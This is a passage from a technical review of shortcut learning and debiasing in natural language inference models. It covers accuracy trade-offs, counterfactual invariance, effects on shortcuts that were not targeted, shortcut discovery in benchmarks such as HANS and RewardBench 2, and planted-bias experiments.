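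The trade-off is therefore much smaller on MNLI and HANS than it was in 2020, because both the methods and the models have improved. Theory still predicts a loss of accuracy in some cases. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple model in which the genuine features don't fully determine the label, so a shortcut helps predict the label on matched data and ignoring it lowers accuracy there.

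## Why removing a shortcut can lower accuracy

A shortcut predicts the label as well on matched test data as it does in training, so a model that stops using it loses some correct answers on that data. The overall drop in accuracy depends first on how common bias-aligned examples are. It also depends on whether the shortcut carries information the model can't get elsewhere, how much training signal the debiasing method discards, and whether the feature is partly relevant to the task.

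### The balance between aligned and conflicting examples

Let p be the share of test examples that are bias-aligned, a the accuracy on them, and b the accuracy on bias-conflicting examples. Then

overall accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose p is 0.85, and debiasing lowers a from 92% to 88% and raises b from 60% to 75%. Overall accuracy falls from 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 87.2% to 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 86.1%. On a test set split evenly between the two kinds, as HANS is, the same change raises accuracy from 76% to 81.5%.

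By the formula given earlier for length corrections, a loss of c points on aligned examples and a gain of g points on conflicting ones change overall accuracy by (1 − p)g − pc. This is zero at the break-even share

p* = g / (g + c),

which is 15/19, or about 0.79, in this example. Debiasing raises overall accuracy on test sets with a smaller share of aligned examples and lowers it on those with a larger share.

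The gain g has to be measured on matched data, because a challenge set can greatly overstate it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested BERT-base on MNLI development examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. It scored 82.5% on the non-entailment examples among them, so it could gain at most 17.5 points there. It scored only 12.9% on the non-entailment half of HANS, a challenge set that depends on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so it could gain far more on that set.

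The identity also leaves out examples on which the shortcut suggests no answer. Debiasing can change accuracy on those too, if it disturbs the model's learning more broadly.

### Information lost with the shortcut

The best possible predictor on matched data uses every feature that helps to predict the label. If a shortcut still helps after the model has used all the other features, ignoring it makes the model's predictions on that data worse.

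To measure that cost, one needs a definition of ignoring a feature. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply one. Let Z be the property that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else had stayed fixed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that changing Z alone leaves the output of a predictor f the same:

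f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For example, a model that predicts whether shoppers will find a review helpful is invariant to sentiment if changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" never changes its output.

Fairness researchers study the same condition, with a personal attribute such as gender in place of the shortcut. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out what it costs. They assume that the attribute is independent of the other background factors U that shape the input, and that U is recoverable from the input and the attribute together. The best invariant predictor then averages the best unrestricted predictions for the actual input and its counterfactual version, weighted by how common each value of the attribute is. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the expected loss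 rises by exactly

I(Z; Y | U),

the information that Z carries about the label Y when U is already known. The cost is zero only if Z adds nothing.

Removing a shortcut can raise a model's loss without lowering its accuracy. Accuracy falls only where the shortcut changes which label is most likely. In a task with two labels and a shortcut that is present half the time, the probability of entailment for a given U might be 0.8 with the shortcut and 0.6 without it. An invariant predictor has to give 0.7 in both cases, which raises its loss slightly, but "entailment" is still the best answer and accuracy stays at 70%. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.4, the invariant predictor would give 0.6 in both cases and always answer "entailment", and accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%.

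No training method can avoid this loss of accuracy on matched data, because the theorem compares the best predictors of each kind. But the loss is larger for a model that extracts little from the rest of the input, which fits He and colleagues' finding that DA lost far more accuracy than BERT.

### What counterfactual invariance promises

Veitch and colleagues' guarantees concern test distributions in which the correlation between shortcut and label differs from that in the training data, not the matched distribution. The causal relationships and the mix of labels stay the same. Under certain assumptions about how the data arose, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors on each of those test distributions.

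A stronger result holds if the correlation is "purely spurious", meaning that the shortcut affects no part of the input that bears on the label, and if every value of the shortcut occurs with more than one label. The invariant predictor then has the lowest worst-case loss of any predictor, invariant or not.

Neither result guarantees that matched accuracy will stay the same, and it fell somewhat in Veitch and colleagues' experiments. One experiment used MNLI, with negation words as the shortcut. During training, they penalised differences between the model's outputs on examples with negation and its outputs on examples with the same label but no negation. The lowest accuracy for any combination of label and negation rose sharply, while overall accuracy fell slightly. When they set the penalty too high, the model gave every input the same label.

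A model can lose accuracy on matched data and still have the best possible accuracy on other data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove this for correlations that come from how examples were selected for the dataset. Under mild conditions, the best invariant predictor in training is also the best of all predictors on a target distribution without that selection. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) similarly proves that a predictor using only the genuine features is optimal wherever the shortcut and label are uncorrelated. Matched accuracy is therefore a poor measure if the shortcut correlates with the label only because of how the data was collected and the correlation won't hold in use.

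### Training signal lost with bias-aligned examples

Product of experts and example reweighting reduce the influence of training examples that a bias-only model can solve. This makes sense if the main model would solve them by the same shortcut. If the main model would have used better evidence, these methods waste useful training data.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested that assumption on MNLI and FEVER. They compared an ordinary BERT-base model with two bias-only models: a BERT model given only the hypothesis or claim, and TinyBERT, which is too small to learn much beyond surface patterns. For validation examples that both the main model and the bias-only model classified correctly, they deleted each word in turn and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. If deleting different words affected the two models' scores,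 the models probably relied on different evidence. They set the cut-off for "different" using two annotators' judgments of 1,000 of these comparisons.

The main model used different evidence from the bias-only model on about 32% of MNLI examples, for both bias-only models tested. On FEVER, it did so on about a third of examples with the claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI contradiction, the hypothesis-only model relied mostly on the word "never", whereas the main model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. The models differed most often on entailed hypotheses and supported claims. On contradictions, the main model largely used the same cues as the bias-only model, so Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest making the reduction in weight depend on the label.

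They conclude that reducing the weight of these examples wastes training data. But they did not train a debiased model with the examples restored, so they did not measure how much this waste lowers accuracy. They also point out that the main model may have been using a different shortcut, which would make the examples less valuable than they look.

Product of experts lowered accuracy on MNLI. Utama and colleagues recovered about a third of that loss by gradually restoring the weight of bias-aligned examples, so at least part of the loss came from reducing the training signal from those examples.

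This part of the accuracy loss is avoidable in principle. Confidence regularization and InterpoLL both keep training on bias-aligned examples, and both lose less accuracy on MNLI than product of experts. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) instead leaves the features of an ordinary model alone and changes only how the classifier uses them. The method assumes that a model that relies on a shortcut has often learned the genuine features too, and it works only if those features can be recovered.

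### A loss of accuracy without a loss of information

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even if the shortcut adds no information and the method discards no examples. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for linear regression with fewer training examples than features.

Their simplest case has two genuine features, z₁ and z₂, and a target y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂, so z₁ and z₂ determine s. There is one training example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do.

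- Without the shortcut, the learner puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, and so predicts 2z₁.
- With the shortcut, it divides the weight equally, 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². It predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

The training example contains no information about z₂, whose true weight is 2. The model gives z₂ a weight of 0 without the shortcut and, in effect, a weight of α with it. Removing the shortcut therefore increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. For example, the model with the shortcut is exactly right if α is 2, but worse than the model without it if α is −1.

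In the general case, let u be the part of the target's true weights that the training data leave undetermined, and v the corresponding part of the shortcut's weights. Without the shortcut, the error is the average of (u·z)² over the test data, where z is the vector of an example's other features. With the shortcut, it is the average of ((u − wv)·z)², where w is the model's weight on the shortcut. Removing the shortcut increases the error when wv approximates u well on the test examples. This can happen even if the training data are balanced so that shortcut and label are independent, because the result also depends on the other features.

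Khani and Liang found similar losses in classifiers trained on 500 to 1,000 labelled examples, averaged over 50 runs. They gave each model the shortcut as an extra input, then removed it. In Double-MNIST, the task is to identify a handwritten digit, and the shortcut is the label of a second digit, which matches the first digit 90% of the time. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photo is wearing lipstick, and the shortcut is whether they are wearing earrings. In the third dataset, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcuts are words for social groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

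| Dataset | With shortcut | Shortcut removed | Shortcut removed, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| CelebA | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Toxic comments | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

In the self-training column, the model with the shortcut first labels a large set of unlabelled examples. A second model, which doesn't receive the shortcut, then trains on both those labels and the original ones. This recovered all of the loss on Double-MNIST and most of it on CelebA. More labelled data also narrowed the gap on Double-MNIST, so enough data can prevent this kind of loss. On the toxic comments, Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining loss to biased labels and to comments that are toxic when they are about some groups but not others. In those cases, the removed words carried information about the label.

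### Shortcuts that are partly relevant

Some features that researchers call shortcuts also affect the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, and its probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A film director's name in a review is low on both, so a sentiment classifier can safely ignore it. Negation in NLI has low sufficiency but high necessity, because deleting "not" from a contradiction usually changes the label.

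Word overlap also has high necessity. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with "teacher" lowers the overlap and makes the pair neutral. Relying on overlap alone is a mistake, but a model that ignored it completely could not do the task.

To test this, Joshi and colleagues used a method that repeatedly removes from a model's representations whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a feature. They tried it on word overlap and on an irrelevant feature they had added, a "!!" at the end of some hypotheses. Removing the "!!" feature had little effect on accuracy. Removing overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the group it affected most, such as non-entailment examples with high overlap. This may help explain why LEACE, another erasure method, reduced accuracy so much in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments.

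Counterfactual invariance has the same drawback. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor invariant to sentiment must ignore the extra detail, even though detail is useful in every setting. Invariance is then the wrong goal, and a model that achieves it will be less accurate than it could be, both on matched data and elsewhere. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply counterfactual invariance to response length in reward models, where partial relevance is a particular concern.

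A feature's correlation with the label is not enough to determine whether the feature is relevant, so someone who knows the task has to decide. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) shows that a feature can be uncorrelated with the label and still affect it, or correlated with it and have no effect. If a feature is partly relevant, removing it altogether lowers accuracy. A method can avoid this loss by weakening the model's reliance on the feature by itself while leaving its combinations with other features intact.

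### When there is no cost

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes the most favourable case for debiasing, in which a genuine feature completely determines the label. The shortcut then adds no information, so the best predictor ignores it even on the training distribution. Ordinary training can still produce a model that uses the shortcut, so debiasing may raise matched accuracy.

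NLI comes close to this case, since the label is supposed to follow from the meaning of the two sentences, but annotators sometimes disagree about it. On disputed examples, the wording of a hypothesis may help predict which label the majority chose, and a model that ignores such cues would lose a little accuracy.

Even when the genuine features determine the label, a debiased model can lose accuracy if it cannot extract them, if the training data are not sufficient to teach them after debiasing, or if the debiasing method damages them. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) suggests that performance on unaltered inputs may worsen because relevant features are damaged or because irrelevant features gain influence. Its remedy is an adjustable penalty on how strongly the correction acts on those inputs.

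### Whether a cost means that debiasing failed

Utama and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to reason better should keep its accuracy on the examples the ordinary model got right, including those that contain the shortcut. On this view, a loss of accuracy on these examples suggests that the debiasing method has only pushed the model towards a different bias.

The objection is that the ordinary model got some of those examples right only because of the shortcut. Suppose it can solve 90% of examples without the shortcut and uses the shortcut for the rest. It scores 100% on bias-aligned examples and 90% on bias-conflicting ones. If debiasing removes the shortcut and teaches the model nothing new, the model guesses among three labels on the remaining 10% and scores 93.3% on both kinds. With p = 0.85, overall accuracy falls from 98.5% to 93.3%, even though the method removed the shortcut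 as intended. Accuracy would stay as high only if the model also learned to solve the examples on which it had used the shortcut.

Khani and Liang's CelebA results are similar. Their reported accuracies for each combination of lipstick and earrings let one calculate scores for aligned examples (both or neither) and conflicting ones (one without the other). Removing the shortcut lowered accuracy on aligned examples from 87.6% to 82.5% and raised it on conflicting examples from 74.7% to 82.4%. Overall accuracy fell because 68% of the examples were aligned, above the roughly 60% at which the loss and gain would cancel out. Self-training then raised the aligned score to 83.8% and left the conflicting score at 82.0%. About a quarter of the fall on aligned examples was therefore avoidable, and the rest was probably accuracy that had depended on the shortcut.

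Whether accuracy drops after debiasing does not by itself prove whether the method worked. Confidence regularization preserved accuracy on MNLI, but the model did poorly on the bias-conflicting half of HANS, so it may have kept its MNLI accuracy partly by continuing to use the shortcut. If accuracy on aligned examples falls far below accuracy on equally difficult conflicting ones, that is stronger evidence of failure, because it indicates overcorrection. A drop on examples where the shortcut suggests no answer is also a bad sign, because the model could not have been relying on the shortcut there.

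## Whether the gains reach biases that were not targeted

Debiasing an NLI model against one shortcut sometimes makes it more robust to another. But when researchers test debiased models on challenge sets for other shortcuts, they find losses at least as often as gains. Methods that weaken several shortcuts at once have done better.

### Hypothesis-only debiasing tested on HANS

He and colleagues tested three product-of-experts BERT models on HANS, each trained with a different bias-only model. One bias-only model uses hand-built features that include word overlap, whereas the hypothesis-only model is not given the premise and so cannot detect overlap. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for entailment, then non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 66.7 and 0.

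| Bias-only model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 |
| Bag of words | 80.8 / 75.2 | 68.5 / 29.5 | 71.5 / 40.3 |
| Hand-built features | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |

The hand-built features helped most on two of the three categories. He and colleagues attribute this to how the bias-only models behave on HANS. The classifier with hand-built features answers "entailment" every time, so it picks out the training examples that can be solved using overlap. The hypothesis-only classifier does only slightly worse on HANS than on MNLI, which suggests that it hasn't learned the overlap shortcut.

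Even so, the hypothesis-only model helped a great deal and gave the best result on lexical overlap. Converted to accuracy, BERT's score on the non-entailment half of HANS rose from about 4% to 36% with this model, compared with 45% with the hand-built features. The hypothesis-only model also reduced accuracy less on the entailment half, so the two overall averages are close, at about 67% and 69%. One possible reason it helped is that the two shortcuts often occur together. A worker who writes an entailed hypothesis by trimming the premise produces both high overlap and typical entailment wording, so reducing the influence of such examples would weaken both cues.

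Chance may explain part of the gain. When BERT was debiased with the hypothesis-only model, its accuracy on non-entailment examples was about 69% for lexical overlap, 14% for subsequence and 26% for constituent. The best scores among the 100 ordinary BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained were 55%, 14% and 24%. Only the lexical overlap gain is clearly outside the range of those ordinary models, whereas BERT's accuracy with the hand-built features exceeded that range in all three categories. The older models DA and ESIM depended much more than BERT on the right features. DA's F1 score for non-entailment never rose above 8.4 with the hypothesis-only model, but reached 27 to 48 with the hand-built features.

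The methods ranked differently on a second test of word overlap, so a gain on HANS doesn't guarantee a gain on other tests of the same shortcut. The second test, a stress test, adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which leaves the label unchanged but lowers the share of their words that also occur in the premise. A model that relies on overlap should then miss entailments. Plain BERT had an F1 score of 19.2 for entailment. Debiasing with the hand-built features lowered the score to 15.0, and using the hypothesis-only model raised it to 27.5. He and colleagues suggest that the added phrase also disrupts models in ways unrelated to overlap.

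### Adding HANS-like examples to the training data

Researchers can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut by adding training examples that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues used the thirty HANS templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, none identical to a HANS example, and added them to the MNLI training set, increasing its size by about 8%.

The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that DA still failed on constructions that depend on word order. MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4% for BERT and from 77.3% to 77.6% for ESIM, but fell from 67.0% to 63.9% for SPINN and from 72.4% to 66.0% for DA.

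Because the training data covered every template, the models could have memorised them. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the training data, and BERT's results on these were mixed. It did well on sentences that begin with an adverb, where "certainly" implies that the rest of the sentence is true and "probably" doesn't.

When the training data lacked entailed passives, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which entails "The actor advised the lawyer", BERT scored 0% on them. The data still contained many passive premises labelled non-entailment, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. The overlap shortcut would have given the right answer. This failure is an example of bias substitution, in which a model comes to rely on another bias instead of the targeted one.

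McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an existing set of comparative sentences, a construction that HANS doesn't contain. Each hypothesis rearranges the words of its premise. For example, "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" becomes "the dog is not more nasty than the cat". Training on HANS-like examples improved BERT's accuracy greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. The gains extended to new constructions and vocabulary, but only for word overlap, the shortcut that the training already targeted.

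### Three debiased shortcuts and seven test sets

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, ran the broadest comparison. They debiased BERT-base against word overlap, hypothesis-only cues or sentence length, each time by example reweighting and by product of experts. They then tested every model on seven adversarial sets:

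- SNLI-hard: SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.
- Surface patterns: MNLI examples in which the hypothesis contains patterns typical of a wrong label.
- HANS.
- Misleading words: examples on which a classifier using individual words and word pairs is confidently wrong.
- Antonyms: pairs that differ by a few words and test knowledge of word meaning.
- Swapped sentences: MNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis exchanged. A contradiction must remain one.
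- Length mismatch: a stress test with sentences of very different lengths.

The table gives plain BERT's accuracy in per cent, then the change in points under each method. RW stands for reweighting and PoE for product of experts. Each score is the median of three runs. The row for other datasets averages results on RTE, SICK, SciTail and a diagnostic set, which Liu and colleagues used to measure general ability.

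| Test set | Plain BERT | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Hypothesis, RW | Hypothesis, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | −3.3 | −3.8 | +0.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| HANS | 63.8 | +5.4 | +7.2 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −6.9 | −4.3 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
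| Antonyms | 85.6 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Other datasets | 58.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −2.6 |

HANS tests word overlap, SNLI-hard and the surface patterns test hypothesis-only cues, and the length stress test covers sentence length. In 34 results on the seven adversarial sets, the test does not match the targeted bias. Of these, 13 are gains, 20 are losses and one is zero. Many are too small to distinguish from chance, but they show no sign of a general improvement. The average on the other datasets fell under all six treatments.

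The word-overlap corrections had the clearest side effects. They raised accuracy on HANS by five to seven points and lowered it on the surface patterns by three to four. Their only other consistent gain, on antonyms, may be part of the same effect. Liu and colleagues point out that the antonym pairs share most of their words, so a model that relies on overlap would label many contradictions as entailments.

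Correcting for length had the worst trade-off. It gained at most half a point on the stress test for length, but lowered accuracy by four to seven points on HANS and about three on MNLI. The length classifier scored only 41.3% on MNLI, about six points better than always guessing the most common label, so even a weak bias-only model can lead to a large loss of accuracy.

Even for the targeted biases, the gains were mostly small, and only those on HANS exceeded one point. Using product of experts against hypothesis-only cues slightly lowered accuracy on both of the sets designed to test for those cues, although Liu and colleagues write that debiasing helped on the corresponding test sets for all three biases.

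Results for hypothesis-only product of experts on HANS also conflict, since He and colleagues found a gain of about 15 points and Liu and colleagues found none. Plain BERT averaged about 52% on HANS in He and colleagues' earlier experiment, hardly better than always answering "entailment", but 63.8% in Liu and colleagues' later one. Some of the earlier gain may therefore be achievable without debiasing, by an ordinary BERT model in a more favourable training run.

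### Correcting several shortcuts at once

Correcting one shortcut may leave the others in place, so Liu and colleagues first tried correcting several together by combining their three bias-only models during training. One version multiplied the example weights, each of which is one minus the probability that a bias-only model gives the correct label. If those probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the example's weight becomes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. This version lowered accuracy on HANS by 9.2 points. The other multiplied all three models' probabilities into the product of experts and lowered accuracy on five of the seven adversarial sets and on MNLI.

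Combining trained models worked much better. An ensemble of the three reweighted models gained 8.7 points on HANS and 1.0 on MNLI, and it matched or beat plain BERT on every adversarial set except one, where it lost half a point. Ensembles often improve accuracy whatever models they combine, and the comparison doesn't include an ensemble of three plain BERT models, so the gain could come partly from averaging. The ensemble also requires running three models at test time.

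The self-debiasing method of Utama and colleagues needs just one bias-only model, the copy of BERT that they trained on 2,000 MNLI examples. To see which shortcuts it had learned, they trained ten such copies and split MNLI's development set in two ways, first by whether word overlap could solve an example and then by whether the hypothesis alone could. The copies scored 79–85% on examples that overlap could solve and 56–59% on the rest. In the hypothesis-only split, the ranges were 72–77% and 48–50%. Each of the ten copies had therefore learned both shortcuts, although one further copy learned nothing and scored at chance.

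Utama and colleagues then tested whether the broader correction also improves accuracy on entailment datasets from other sources. They trained models on MNLI with confidence regularization, once using word-overlap features and once using the briefly trained copy. The table gives plain BERT's accuracy in per cent and the debiased models' change from it in percentage points. The last column shows the version that gradually weakens the debiasing during training.

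| Dataset | Plain BERT | Word overlap targeted | No named target | No named target, weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Diagnostic set | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Targeting overlap helped on two datasets and hurt on two, for an average gain of 0.4 points. Without a named target, the model improved on all four, by an average of 1.1 points. Most of these differences are below one point, so the consistent improvement is stronger evidence than the size of any single gain. The method also improved results on the fact verification challenge set and on non-duplicate pairs in the paraphrase detection challenge set, without a description of either task's shortcuts.

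A different approach changes the training data and leaves the training method alone. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained the language model GPT-2 to write new NLI examples, then removed those that strengthened known correlations. They measured each correlation between a feature and a label with the statistic

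z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n),

where n is the number of examples that have the feature and p̂ is the share of them with that label. If a word occurs in 900 examples and half are contradictions, z is about 10.6. For a word with the same share in only 36 examples, z is about 2.1. The statistic is therefore highest for features that are both common and predictive.

The features included single words and word pairs, hypothesis length, the ratio of the two sentences' lengths, word overlap, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. The algorithm processes the data in batches, rejects any example that has one of the features most strongly correlated with its label, and updates the statistics as the new dataset grows. It rejected about 85% of the examples from a generator trained on SNLI in the ordinary way, so Wu and colleagues retrained the generator to make examples that would be rejected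 less likely.

BERT models trained on the new datasets gained up to 13.3 points on HANS, up to 2.8 on sets that test hypothesis-only cues, and up to 4.2 on average across the adversarial sets that Liu and colleagues assembled. The filter covers word overlap and hypothesis-only cues, so the first two gains are on targeted biases. The third is better evidence of broad robustness because the adversarial sets also test skills such as recognising antonyms, but the filter covers some of the shortcuts in those sets too.

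This approach doesn't always avoid the accuracy cost. On SNLI, adding filtered examples to the unfiltered original data raised accuracy on SNLI-hard from 80.3% to 81.8%, with no loss on the ordinary test set. Filtering the original data as well raised SNLI-hard accuracy to 82.8%, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set from 90.5% to 88.1%.

More varied training data can help, even without new examples written for the purpose. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on MNLI combined with three other NLI datasets. Its average adversarial score rose from 77.8% to 80.7%, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly. Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base had already raised the average from 72.4% to 77.8% and improved every adversarial score in their comparison. None of the debiasing methods they tested for a single shortcut brought such a general improvement.

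### Searching for shortcuts that no one has named

A challenge set can only reveal the shortcut that its designers had in mind. UNMASK, a search procedure by Ravuru and Srivastava, looks for other shortcuts. In their MNLI experiment, a language model proposed 625 patterns from a sample of 5,000 examples. Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty and duplicate patterns, which left 172, and kept the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

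They then edited each pattern out of some examples and found that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Removing one of the three versions of word overlap lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average. The search also found a length shortcut: a hypothesis more than one and a half times as long as the premise suggests "neutral". The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The test did not show that either model relied on this pattern, but it used only 27 edited examples, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

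The same experiments provide more evidence on untargeted biases. SCER, a debiasing method that used only the presence of negation words, still raised BERT's average on HANS from 52.4% to 59.6%. Product of experts reached 63.8% using the nine patterns that BERT relied on, three of which were versions of word overlap. It reached 60.5% in one run using ten single words instead, although these cannot express overlap between two sentences. A method that specifies no shortcut and only gives more weight to examples the first model got wrong reached 58.2%.

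For BERT on HANS, more than half of the gain can come from methods that do not target word overlap. Much of it may be a general effect of giving difficult examples more weight in training. BERT also started near 52% in these experiments, which left the most room for such an effect. RoBERTa started at 74.5%, and debiasing it against negation added less than one point.

A correction therefore helps most on tests that closely match the features it targets. Its effect on other shortcuts is unpredictable and often slightly negative, but the claim that debiasing helps "only for the bias targeted" is too strong. Most of the evidence comes from BERT-base and relies heavily on HANS, so it's weaker for other models and other shortcuts.

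Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, the benchmark for reward models, for patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses. The table shows some of the patterns they found. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of the stated outcome are twice as high when the pattern is present.

| Domain | Pattern in the response | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
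| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "step by step" | chosen | 3.8 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.0 |

In the sixth domain, precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. The domain may have no such shortcuts, or the search may have missed them, because it only finds patterns that a short piece of code can check. It can't find shortcuts based on topic, tone or meaning.

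These are patterns in the benchmark, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on them. In their experiments on film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" passed the statistical tests, but removing them while preserving the review's sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions, so passing the tests does not show that a model relies on a word. Similarly, an apology in the Safety domain may be part of a correct refusal rather than a shortcut.

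Long responses are more often wrong in RewardBench 2's Focus domain but more often right in *Long-form RewardBench*. Correcting for length would therefore tend to raise scores on Focus and lower them on *Long-form RewardBench*.

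## Experiments with planted biases and probes of trained models

Challenge sets can miss shortcuts that nobody has identified, so some researchers plant known shortcuts and measure how closely a model follows them. Others examine a trained model's internal representations to see whether they still contain information about the shortcut.

### One planted shortcut

He et al. added a label phrase, such as "contradiction and", to the start of every hypothesis in SNLI, the image-caption corpus. In the training data, the phrase gave the correct label at a chosen rate and a random label otherwise. In the test data, the label was always random, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

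A mild version of this shortcut did little harm to ordinary models' accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the rate exceeded 60%, and at 90% it was about 20% lower than without the planted words. Product of experts limited the fall to about 5%, using a bias-only model that received the whole hypothesis with no indication of which word was the shortcut.

The debiased models started from a lower accuracy because the bias-only model also picked up useful information from the hypotheses. As an ideal case, He and colleagues deleted exactly the examples that the planted word gave away and trained on the rest. This beat ordinary training, and when the word gave away a large share of examples, accuracy fell only because few remained. If the word always gives the correct label, product of experts cannot work, since the bias-only model predicts every label correctly and the main model's gradient is zero.

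### A targeted shortcut and a hidden one

Planting two biases in a dataset makes it possible to test whether a model debiased against one switches to the other. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) planted two in each of six tasks and debiased BERT against only one. The targeted bias is a single word or symbol that signals the label, and the hidden bias is an overlap between the two inputs.

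| Task | What the model must decide | Targeted bias | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Whether sequence 1 starts with a larger number than sequence 2 | An added "1" or "2" | Matching last or next-to-last numbers |
| Sum | Whether the first five numbers add up to more in sequence 1 | Same | Same |
| Factorization | Whether the first five numbers of either sequence add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13 | Same | Same |
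| Lexical inference | Whether two words are synonyms or antonyms | "like" or "love" in place of "hate" | Same or different opening words |
| Logical inference | Whether a statement with "and" and "or" follows from a list of names | "running" or "cycling" in place of "walking" | Same or different closing words |
| Commonsense inference | Which person a pronoun refers to | "Inside" or "Within" in place of "In" | Same or different opening phrase |

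Each shortcut has one form for each label, so its absence does not indicate the label. Some examples contain neither shortcut. The planted words and matches do not affect the correct answer.

Ravichander and colleagues measure reliance on a shortcut by how often the model predicts the label that the shortcut suggests. For the targeted bias w₁, with w₂ for the hidden bias, t for the feature that determines the correct answer and y′ for the prediction, this is

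p(y′ | w₁) = Σ_t Σ_w₂ p(y′ | w₁, w₂, t) p(w₂) p(t).

The shortcuts and the true feature vary independently, so if a model ignores w₁, its predictions match w₁ half the time and it scores 0.5. A model that always follows w₁ scores 1, and a score below 0.5 indicates overcorrection.

The experiments tested example reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization, whose formulas appear in the section on accuracy costs. Instead of predictions from a trained bias-only model, the methods used the probabilities that a model relying only on the targeted bias would give, with 0.5 for examples without that bias. The methods therefore had better information about the bias than they would have in practice.

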